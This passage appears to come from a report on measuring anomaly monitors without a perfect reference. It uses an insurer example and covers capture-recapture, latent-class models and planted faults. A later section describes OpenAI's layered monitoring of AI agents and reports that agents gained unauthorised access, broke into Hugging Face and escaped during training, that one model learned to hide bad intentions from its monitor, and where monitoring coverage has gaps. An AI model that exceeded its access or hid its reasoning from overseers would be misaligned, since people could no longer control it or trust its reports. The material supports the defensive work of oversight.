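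By the rule of three, radiologists would have to read 3,000 of the "normal" X-rays and find no disease to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 1,000 showed it. They would also be looking for rare abnormalities in images that a machine had already cleared, which is when people miss the most. A hospital could reduce both problems by mixing the audit images, unmarked, into the ordinary workload. Nash and colleagues recommend giving radiologists some random normal images anyway, because they worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

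## How can the two be compared when no reviewer can serve as the standard?

Even the best available people miss faults, so the insurer can't rely on a senior handler to settle a disputed file. It needs a way to compare its monitor with its reviewers without treating anyone's verdict as the truth.

### Experts as the answer key

Suppose a batch of claims contains 100 faulty decisions. The insurer's reference standard is a panel of senior handlers, which finds 70 of the faults. The monitor finds 60, the ordinary handlers also find 60, and there are no false alarms. The panel trained the handlers, so it finds every fault they find. The monitor works differently, and only 42 of the 60 faults it finds are among the panel's 70.

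| | True recall | Recall against the panel | True precision | Precision against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 60% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Monitor | 60% | 60% | 100% | 70% |

The monitor and the handlers are equally good, but the panel's verdicts make the handlers look far better. The 18 faults that the monitor found and the panel missed count as false alarms. A monitor that found all 100 faults would have a measured precision of 70%, and it could get a perfect score only by missing the same 30 faults as the panel.

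Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new scan against an older one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that they assume the reference is always right, so they count every disagreement as the new test's error. This can make the new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it tends to err on the same patients as the reference. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often had little effect on a comparison of two tests. The estimated difference between them was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not, as is the case with the handlers and the monitor here.

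Using a language model as the standard has a similar effect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had some models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers they shared. It also underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

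An operator can partly fix this by having someone check the unexpected findings. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a language-model checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers who examined each one confirmed 263. Anyone who assumed the published papers were correct would have counted all 263 as false alarms. The possible faults that BenchGuard found and the experts had not flagged would also have been counted as false alarms. Checking a reported mistake is also easier than finding one, because the reviewer already knows where to look.

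This corrects precision but not recall. If the insurer knew the panel's error rates, it could use them to correct the monitor's scores. But according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, the usual formulas require the panel's errors to be independent of the monitor's.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't all see. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

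The insurer can treat its monitor and its reviewers as the two catches. Let both search the same batch of claims, without the reviewers seeing the alerts, and let experts confirm what each one finds. The monitor finds 60 anomalies, the reviewers find 40, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor therefore caught half of the reviewers' 40. If it also caught half of all the others, its 60 are half the total:

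total = (monitor's findings × reviewers' findings) / findings in common = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

Together they found 80 different anomalies, so about 40 escaped both. The monitor's estimated recall is 50% and the reviewers' is 33%.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies an adjusted formula for small samples to two disease registers. For the insurer's data, that formula gives 118 instead of 120. The 95% interval runs from about 90 to 146, but it allows only for chance. According to the Dutch study, the method also requires that both lists cover the same fixed population and that somebody can tell when two entries refer to the same case. If the insurer failed to match five of the 20 shared findings, perhaps because the monitor and the handler described them differently, the estimate would rise from 120 to 160.

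The remaining conditions, that neither list depends on the other and that every case is equally easy to catch, are much harder to satisfy. Suppose there are 200 anomalies, 100 of each of two kinds. The monitor catches each anomaly of the first kind with a probability of 0.8, and the reviewers catch each with a probability of 0.1. For the second kind, these probabilities are reversed. On average, each side finds 80 + 10 = 90 anomalies, and both find the same 8 of each kind, or 16 in total. The formula then gives 90 × 90 / 16, or about 506 anomalies, instead of the actual 200.

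The error goes the other way when the same anomalies are easy for both sides to catch. In the second row below, each side has a 0.8 probability of catching each of the first 100 anomalies and a 0.1 probability of catching each of the other 100. In the third row, neither side can catch any of the other 100.

| 200 anomalies | Each side finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated recall of each | True recall of each |
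|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite strengths | 90 | 16 | 506 | 18% | 45% |
| Same strengths | 90 | 65 | 125 | 72% | 45% |
| Half invisible to both | 80 | 64 | 100 | 80% | 40% |

The estimate in the third row is exactly right for the anomalies that somebody could have found but omits all the others, so more data would make the insurer more confident in the wrong number.

If the insurer can tell the two kinds of anomaly apart, it can correct the estimate in the first row by applying the formula to each kind separately. That gives 80 × 10 / 8 = 100 for each kind, for the correct total of 200. This works because the two sides' findings are independent within each kind. The same method corrects the second row but not the third, because there are no findings to put into the formula.

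With only two lists, the insurer can't test for dependence it doesn't know about, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. Knowing how the lists were made can still suggest the direction of the dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database often report it to the others too. The databases then share more cases than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low. The insurer's estimate would also be too low if its reviewers could see the alerts. Choosing at random which files the reviewers read removes one source of dependence, but the reviewers may still recognise the same faults as the monitor.

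The French review recommends at least three sources. The insurer could add a language-model reviewer as the third, but it would still need an assumption that it cannot test. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show how much the choice of assumption can matter. They used four lists that together named 4,400 civilians killed in the Kosovo war. Assuming that two of the lists, both based on interviews with refugees, were independent, they estimated a total of 9,691. A common alternative assumption about how all four lists interact gives 16,941. They found independence easier to defend, because the interviewers had covered similar areas and had not deliberately sought or avoided each other's witnesses. When no assumption suits the data, they advise giving no estimate.

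They also recommend varying the assumption to see how far the answer moves. For two lists, this means choosing an odds ratio. Take the odds that the monitor catches an anomaly that the reviewers caught, and divide them by the odds that it catches one they missed. Independence means a ratio of 1, and in general

escaped both = odds ratio × (found by monitor only × found by reviewers only) / found by both

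For the insurer, this is the odds ratio × 40 × 20 / 20. A ratio of 2 gives 80 escaped anomalies and a ratio of 0.5 gives 20. The ratios in the first two rows of the table above, about 0.1 and 9, would change the insurer's estimate from 40 to about 4 or 350, so reporting only the 40 would hide most of the uncertainty.

Comparing the two sides doesn't require knowing the total number of anomalies. If the total is N, the monitor's recall is 60/N and the reviewers' is 40/N, so the monitor catches 1.5 times as many anomalies whatever N is. The comparison requires that both sides searched the whole batch and that the experts confirmed the right findings, but it doesn't require independence.

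### Latent-class models

Unlike capture-recapture, latent-class models don't need experts to confirm each anomaly. They treat each file's true status, faulty or sound, as a hidden ("latent") class, and estimate every checker's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the checkers.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version in 1979. The method starts with a guess about which files are faulty, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each checker's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the answers settle. Checkers who tend to agree with the others end up with more influence than erratic ones.

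Whether this can work depends partly on how many unknown numbers there are. Let p be the share of files that are faulty, r₁ and r₂ the recall of the monitor and the reviewers, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of sound files that they wrongly flag. If their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, then

share flagged by both = p × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

Similar formulas give the shares flagged by the monitor only, by the reviewers only and by neither. Together, the formulas contain five unknowns. The insurer observes four shares, but they add up to 1, so only three are independent.

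As a result, very different explanations fit the same data perfectly. Say that out of 1,000 files, the monitor and the reviewers both flag the same 40, the monitor alone flags another 60, the reviewers alone flag another 20, and neither flags the remaining 880. If the monitor is always right, 100 files are faulty and the reviewers have a recall of 40%. If the reviewers are always right, 60 files are faulty and the monitor has a recall of 67%. Many explanations in between fit equally well, and a million more files from the same source would not help the insurer choose among them.

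In 1980 S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that a second population with a different rate of disease can supply the missing information. The insurer could have the monitor and the reviewers judge 1,000 claims from its new web form and 1,000 made by telephone:

| Flagged by | Web claims | Telephone claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 230 | 65 |
| Monitor only | 150 | 105 |
| Reviewers only | 110 | 95 |
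| Neither | 510 | 735 |

If the monitor were always right, the reviewers' recall would be 230 / 380, or 61%, on web claims and 65 / 170, or 38%, on telephone claims. If the reviewers were always right, the monitor's recall would be 68% on web claims and 41% on telephone claims. The method assumes that each checker is equally accurate in both groups, which rules out both explanations. The figures fit a fault rate of 40% for web claims and 10% for telephone claims, if the monitor has a recall of 80%, the reviewers have a recall of 70%, and each wrongly flags 10% of sound files.

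The second group adds one unknown, its own fault rate, and three more observations. A third checker can do the same job with a single group:

| Checkers | Groups | Unknowns | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Even with enough observations, a mirror-image solution remains, in which the labels "faulty" and "sound" are swapped and every checker does worse than guessing. The insurer has to rule this out by assuming that its checkers flag faulty files more often than sound ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes an equivalent assumption about language models.

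*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions of the Hui-Walter method: the groups have different rates of disease, each test is equally accurate in every group, and the tests are conditionally independent.

The first assumption can fail in practice. A team testing African livestock for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, planned to use live animals and animals at abattoirs as its two populations. But the observed rates were similar, so the second population added little information. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* explains that the team had to combine the populations and rely partly on earlier beliefs about one test's accuracy.

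For human reviewers, it is also hard to satisfy both of the first two assumptions. The method needs groups with different fault rates, but people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare (the prevalence effect described earlier). The insurer can reduce the problem by shuffling web and telephone claims together, so that reviewers see a single overall rate.

An operator may also have no obvious second group. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), which applies the method to machine learning classifiers, suggests splitting the data statistically into hidden subpopulations. Such a split could easily break the assumption of equal accuracy, because the features that separate the groups may also make one group's files harder to judge.

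### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Conditional independence means that, among files with the same true status, one checker is equally likely to err whether or not the other does. If the monitor misses 20% of faulty files and the reviewers miss 30%, 6% of faulty files should get past both. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why medical tests often violate this assumption. The tests may measure the same substance in the blood, and they may all miss mild cases. The insurer's monitor and reviewers similarly depend on the same description of the damage, and both will find a glaring error more easily than a subtle one.

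An extreme example shows what happens then. Out of 1,000 files, 100 are faulty. Two language models that are nearly copies of each other catch the same 60 faults and wrongly flag the same 50 sound files. A human reviewer catches 80 faults and wrongly flags 18 sound files, with errors unrelated to the models'. The method of Dawid and Skene fits these verdicts perfectly by treating the two models as infallible:

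| | True recall | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each language model | 60% | 100% |
| Human reviewer | 80% | 45% |

The estimated number of faults is 110, the number of files that the models flagged. The 32 real faults that only the person found count as false alarms, so the calculation uses the two models as the standard even though nobody decided to trust them.

Real language models make overlapping errors even though they are not copies of one another. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a set of questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that choosing more accurate models may not make their errors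 more independent.

Choosing the same wrong answer isn't quite what matters to the insurer, whose checkers can only say "faulty" or "sound". It needs to know whether they go wrong on the same files. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

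9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A majority vote may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have known which one without the answer key.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested the assumption of independence on two detectors of AI-written text. Of 1.77 million pages written by people, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI-written text from one benchmark, however, their misses had a correlation of 0.27. If each detector missed 20% of such pages, both would miss 4% under independence, but about 8% with a correlation of 0.27. An estimate that assumes independence therefore puts the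 amount of AI-written text too low. The researchers could discover this only because they already knew which pages were AI-written.

These studies compare software with software. A human reviewer and a threshold on a measured quantity work very differently, so their errors may overlap less than those of two programs, but that needs to be measured too.

Newer latent-class models include extra terms for shared errors. In the Hui-Walter design with two checkers, adding one such term for faulty files and another for sound ones would raise the number of unknowns from six to eight. Adding more groups of claims would not be enough to determine them, because each group's table is a blend of one table for faulty files and another for sound ones. If those two tables can take any form, many different pairs produce the same blends. The insurer would need another checker whose errors have a different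 source, or outside knowledge of the error rates.

An imperfect latent-class model can still be worth using. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but that treating an imperfect test as the truth was much worse.

### Planted anomalies

The insurer can plant some faults itself, so that it knows the right answer in those cases. Airports have done this for years with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the planted images serve to make threats less rare, give officers feedback that real bags almost never provide, and let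 airports measure how many threats each officer catches. At many airports, officers who score below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where officers caught 88% of the planted threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images for realism. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they found that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Officers also often complained that no terrorist would hide a weapon where the image showed it, for example on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray than onto a bag.

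Officers caught 88% of the images overall. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. They might also learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

The insurer could plant a fault by taking a correct refusal and altering the policy so that it covers the damage. If the monitor and the reviewers both search the same planted files, the insurer can measure each one's true recall on those files and how often they miss the same faults. Suppose the monitor catches 60 of 100 planted faults, the reviewers catch 50, and 40 are caught by both. If their detections were independent, the expected overlap would be 30. Since 30 faults escaped both, the odds ratio is 40 × 30 / (20 × 10), or 6. If real faults behaved the same way, the estimate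 of 40 anomalies missed by both in the capture-recapture example would rise to 240.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) made this kind of comparison using errors planted in astrophysics papers. Across ten AI reviewing systems, the average correlation between two systems' detections was 0.39. Systems with similar detection rates still found noticeably different errors, so a second system could catch some of what the first missed.

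However, real faults may not behave like planted ones. Somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so the test leaves out faults nobody has imagined. If the insurer planted faults before anyone had read the court ruling on blocked drains, none would have concerned blocked drains. This gap affects the comparison as well as the totals, because human reviewers are supposed to be good at finding unexpected faults. A test made entirely of known faults will tend to favour software designed to find them.

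The mix of planted faults also matters. The checker in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, but its recall ranged from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical errors. If it also found 60% of the real mistakes, the 263 confirmed ones would imply a total of about 438 in the 60 papers. That estimate would change if the real mistakes were subtler than the planted ones or came in a different mix.

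Planting also makes faults more common, which probably makes reviewers better at finding them. An audit of 1,000 random files contains about seven faults, and adding 50 planted ones would raise the rate from 0.7% to 5.4%. Airports want this effect, but an insurer that wants to know how its reviewers perform on ordinary days should plant fewer faults over a longer period.

### When experts disagree about what an anomaly is

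All these methods assume that each file is either faulty or sound, even if nobody knows which, but that may not be true in some cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to score eight aspects of 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.40 often treated as the minimum.

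The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an operator would most want a clear standard. Interviews suggested that this reflected different approaches, not just carelessness. One approach put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores would match none of these approaches. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but their differences were consistent enough that more careful rating probably would not have removed them.

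Forcing people to choose one answer can make such disagreements look like mistakes. A handler and a language-model reviewer may both accept either "faulty" or "sound" as a reasonable verdict on a file. If the handler picks "sound" and the model picks "faulty", the insurer records an error even though each would have accepted the other's verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They compared this with the usual method on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Language-model judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller answers.

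Adding more judges may not settle the matter either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested essays, one examiner disagreed with the other two, and 22 of 26 language models leaned towards the pair. A vote among all 29 would favour the pair by a wide margin, but models with similar training could easily share an incorrect preference. A latent-class model would probably have the same problem, because it finds whatever hidden division best explains the verdicts, and that could be the majority's opinion about what counts as a fault.

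Experts and models may also agree about which cases are worse but disagree about where to draw the line. *FUSE* (2026) compared a language-model judge with three specialists in chemical and biological safety. On one set of 50 items, the judge ranked the items much as the specialists did on average, but scored them about 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. One specialist also scored about 11 points below the other two. A threshold of 60 would therefore set a different standard depending on who scored the items.

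The insurer can separate questions of fact from questions of judgement. The methods above apply to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a letter gives the wrong deadline. A question of judgement, such as whether a customer's delay in reporting a leak was "unreasonable", may have no correct answer, so the insurer can score the monitor against each school of opinion separately. If a strict handler agrees with 40 of the monitor's 50 alerts and a lenient one agrees with 25, its precision is 80% by the first standard and 50% by the second. Choosing between the standards is a policy decision that more sampling cannot settle.

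| Method | Main assumptions | Direction of bias when they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score the monitor against experts | The experts are right about every case | The monitor looks worse if it finds real faults that they missed, and better if it shares their errors |
| Capture-recapture with two lists | The lists are independent, both cover the same cases, and somebody can match the findings | Shared blind spots make the total too low and recall too high; opposite strengths do the reverse |
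| Latent-class model with two checkers and two groups | Fault rates differ between groups, each checker's accuracy does not, and errors are conditionally independent | Shared misses make recall too high and the number of faults too low; changes in accuracy between groups can bias results either way |
| Latent-class model with three checkers | Errors are conditionally independent | Checkers that share errors look too good, and one that disagrees with them looks too bad |
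| Planted anomalies | Planted faults resemble real ones in kind, difficulty and frequency | Recall is too high if planted faults are easier to spot or more common, and too low if they are harder |
| Any of these, when experts disagree about the standard | Each case has one correct answer | No single direction, because the result depends on whose standard the operator adopts |

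## How can thresholds, language models and experts share the work?

The insurer's experts could not read 100,000 files a month, even if they agreed on every standard, and its automated monitor tracks only the statistics someone chose in advance. A language-model reviewer can read every file and needs no preset statistic. The insurer could, for example, instruct it to compare each letter with the policy and report anything that looks wrong.

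Language models are usually used as reviewers because there is too much for people to check. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argues that people cannot practically check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a model that programs better than they do, but that another language model can read the reasoning the first model writes down as it works. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports a researcher's view that AI agents now do too much for people to monitor without more AI. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes using language models to look for failures that nobody had listed. The reviewing model studies how users react to an answer, because their reactions often show that it didn't help them even when they haven't realised anything is wrong.

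The insurer still needs thresholds after a language model has flagged files. Suppose the model reads each file for 3p, so a month's files cost £3,000 instead of the £800,000 that handlers would cost at £8 a file. If it catches 80% of the 700 faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, it flags 560 + 993 = 1,553 files. Handlers with time for 1,000 reviews can't read them all, so someone has to decide which come first and whether any is urgent enough to wake a person at night. A wrongly refused £50,000 claim for a house fire might be, but an £80 claim for a phone probably isn't. The language model can estimate how serious each case is, but the insurer still sets the threshold for waking someone.

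### Could a language model take an expert's place?

In the studies from earlier sections, language models agreed only partly with experts. The best single model in the BenchGuard study found 13 of the 24 faults experts had found, and the safety judge in *FUSE* ranked items much as specialists did but scored them about 24 points higher. An operator might therefore trust a language model to rank items before trusting it to set the cutoff for review.

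The insurer can run its own test. Three senior handlers and the model all judge the same 200 files, without seeing one another's verdicts. The insurer then leaves out each handler in turn and compares that handler's agreement with the other two with the model's:

| Handler left out | Handler's average agreement with the other two | Model's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 77% |
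| B | 78% | 78% |
| C | 72% | 81% |

In these invented figures, the model agrees with the others about as often as A or B does, and more often than C. On 200 files, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The files should include plenty of faulty decisions, because agreement means little when faults are rare. Even then, a model that had learned the handlers' mistakes would pass.

The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna, but it acknowledges that it had tuned the instructions for Sol.

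### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's internal monitoring combines all three kinds of checker. The company's own post of 29 October 2026, in which OpenAI describes the system, names four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each layer does:

| Layer | What it examines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest |
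| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Signs of deception, unauthorised actions or manipulated tests go to layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agent | The purpose of the task and the agent's available history | The investigator reconstructs what happened, running code if necessary |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents, for sensitive work | The security investigator decides whether to alert a person |

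An activation probe is a small classifier applied to a language model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce as it runs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to collect labelled examples and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Layer 0 therefore applies a threshold to a measured quantity, and it depends on the examples used to train the probe. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it adds the random 5%.

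Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar systems for detecting misuse, in which probes run first and a language model second. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), known tricks for getting round safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

A chain saves money because only a few cases reach the expensive layers. But each layer can miss real cases, and later layers can't recover them. If each of four layers forwarded 90% of the real cases that reached it, 66% of all real cases (0.9⁴) would reach the responders. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

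The size of the random sample also matters. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some internal traffic, and that this traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, misconduct has to appear in about 350 transcripts for the sample to have an even chance of including one of them, compared with 14 transcripts at a 5% rate.

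Reviewer models have less to review when agents write down less of their reasoning. Axios reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes down its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Training can make the problem worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning mostly taught it to hide them. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags something during training, so that the model has no incentive to fool the monitor.

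### Who gets woken up?

OpenAI reports short response times. In the September escape described earlier, staff investigated while the training run was still going, according to Business Today. High-priority security alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is switched on. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only cases in which the monitors raised an alert.

OpenAI says that false alarms prevent it from paging people around the clock for every kind of work. It pages people at any hour only for the training of its most advanced models. For most other work, alerts reach people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

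The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, not a training run. Under these rules, an alert about a similar evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, unless the software paused the work automatically. Some critical alerts already trigger an automatic pause, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would stop the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help when the responder is asleep, but it would also stop legitimate work whenever nobody dismissed a false alarm in time.

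Coverage has been a problem too. METR and Redwood Research tested the version in use until 21 July and found several gaps. OpenAI says it has closed most of them. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI treats monitoring as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each falls short.

### Dividing 1,000 reviews

The insurer has a simpler version of the same staffing problem. Each month its monitor flags 1,000 decisions, 300 of them faulty, and its handlers have time to read 1,000 files. They could read every flagged case, or read fewer of them and randomly audit some of the 99,000 unflagged decisions, 400 of which are faulty.

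The table shows the expected results of five ways of dividing the time, assuming that the handlers judge correctly and read flagged files in random order. The middle columns give the chance that the audit includes at least one example of a new kind of fault among the unflagged decisions. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Flagged / random reviews | Faults corrected | Chance of meeting a fault affecting 1,000 decisions | Chance of meeting a fault affecting 50 decisions | Upper limit on missed faults if the audit finds none |
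|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 300 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 900 / 100 | 270 | 64% | 5% | 2,970 |
| 800 / 200 | 241 | 87% | 10% | 1,485 |
| 500 / 500 | 152 | 99% | 22% | 594 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 4 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 297 |

The fault affecting 1,000 decisions could be the refusals for blocked drains after the court ruling, if the model's confidence in them is high enough that the monitor doesn't flag them. An audit of 200 files would probably include one of these refusals in the first month, and a handler who had read the ruling would recognise the mistake. All of these audits would probably miss a fault affecting 50 decisions for at least a month. Reading only flagged cases corrects the largest number of known faults, but it can't detect either of these two.

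Like the earlier audit of 500 files, none of these splits measures the monitor's recall well in a single month, so the insurer would have to pool results from several months.

Moving 200 reviews from the queue to the audit leaves 59 more faults uncorrected. If each costs £200, as in the earlier example, that is £11,800 a month. Paying handlers for 200 extra reviews would cost £1,600. An insurer that can find another 33 hours of handlers' time should keep all its queue reviews and do the audit as well. If it can't, it should rank the flagged files and skip the 200 least suspicious. If only 10% of those were faulty, skipping them would leave 20 faults uncorrected instead of 60.

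A language model can help rank the queue, but it shouldn't choose the audit files or filter them first. If it did, the audit would miss the faults that the language model misses, and, as described in the last section, different language models often make the same mistakes.

### How retuning preserves a blind spot

The audit also supplies evidence that the alerts cannot. Suppose the insurer decides to improve its monitor using only last month's alerts, and sorts them by the model's confidence:

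| Confidence in the refusal | Alerts | Faulty | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The second group looks like a waste of time, so the insurer stops flagging refusals above 0.60. Precision rises from 30% to 40%, and everyone is pleased with the shorter queue. But recall has fallen from 43% to 34%. (By the earlier cost calculation, anything above 4% was worth reading.)

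Next month's alerts will contain no reviewed refusals above 0.60, so they can't show that the change was a mistake. They may lead the insurer to cut the limit again, but never to flag payments, because nobody has reviewed one. Training a classifier on these results can do more damage. If the insurer labels every unflagged decision as sound, the training data will include 400 mislabelled faulty decisions, and the classifier will learn not to flag similar cases.

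A few hundred random files a month break this circle, provided the insurer weights them as described earlier.

### When to ask an expert

The audit could run every month, or only when the insurer has reason to think the model's accuracy has changed. MLDemon, the method from Ginart and colleagues described earlier, automates that choice.

A short calculation, leaving out constants, shows why tracking accuracy closely is expensive. Estimating accuracy to within ε takes about 1/ε² judgements. If accuracy can change by at most Δ with each decision, the estimate stays good for about ε/Δ decisions. Experts therefore have to judge a share of roughly

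(1/ε²) / (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³

Halving the acceptable error means eight times as much reading, while halving the speed of drift halves the reading.

MLDemon fits a straight line relating past changes in accuracy to changes in a drift statistic. If the line predicts well and the statistic is steady, MLDemon postpones the next batch of expert judgements.

Expert review can wait even longer if the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some limit. Suppose the limit is 95%, the latest estimate is 99%, the acceptable error is one percentage point and accuracy can fall by at most one point a month. Accuracy then can't fall to the limit for about three months, so the experts can work on something else until then.

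These guarantees assume gradual change, but a court ruling causes a sudden one. If the insurer's experts had just judged a batch of claims, MLDemon might not schedule another review for weeks, while the insurer wrongly refused 1,000 claims a month. Someone who knew about the ruling could have requested a review the same day.

### Writing down what experts know

*Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to store that kind of knowledge. Its example is an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers' average age falls but the model still works. If a competitor advertises to the same people, young customers change how they visit the shop and start to leave, and the model's predictions go wrong. Monitoring software detects a change in the inputs in both cases but can't distinguish the harmful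 change from the harmless one. Someone in marketing probably could, but the engineer on call often has little to do with marketing.

The engineers therefore interview experts in advance about events that could disrupt the model. For each event they record how the inputs would change, how sure the expert is, how severe the effect would be, how long it would last and what to do about it. An expert who is almost certain that a campaign will bring in customers with an average age of 18 might give 18 with a spread of 1.

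When the monitor detects a change in the inputs, software calculates how well each recorded event explains the new data. Suppose 5% of the insurer's claims normally concern roofs, and an expert expects 15% after a storm. If four of the next 20 claims concern roofs, the storm makes that result

(0.15 / 0.05)⁴ × (0.85 / 0.95)¹⁶ ≈ 14

times as likely as normal conditions do. (The full method also allows for the expert's uncertainty about the 15%.) This ratio is called a Bayes factor, and Leest and colleagues used a threshold of 5 in their tests. The engineer would see "probably a storm" and the expert's advice, instead of an unexplained alert.

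In tests on simulated events, accurate estimates worked best, but a poor estimate could still identify the right event if the expert had said they were unsure. Leest and colleagues left open whether real experts can describe events in enough detail and whether engineers would find the result helpful. Another limitation is that the method looks for an explanation only after the inputs change. The ruling on blocked drains didn't change the inputs, so the insurer would need a separate rule that a relevant ruling triggers a review on its own.

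### A daily list at EDF

The French electricity company EDF uses a system in production that shares this work. Every day, EDF forecasts the next day's output and operating conditions at its power plants in half-hour steps. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, TAMIS, which checks those forecasts for odd patterns. Experts can't read all the forecasts, since the three datasets in the paper alone cover 9,453 series of measurements. TAMIS ranks the anomalies and emails the experts a short daily report of only the highest-ranked ones, much as the Delphi group gave its reviewers a ranked list.

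Experts shape the system well before anyone reads the email. EDF's specialists suggested 36 features to measure, such as the day's highest value or the number of missing values, and the developers kept the ten most useful. The developers found ten more by adding artificial faults to normal data and testing which features revealed the faults.

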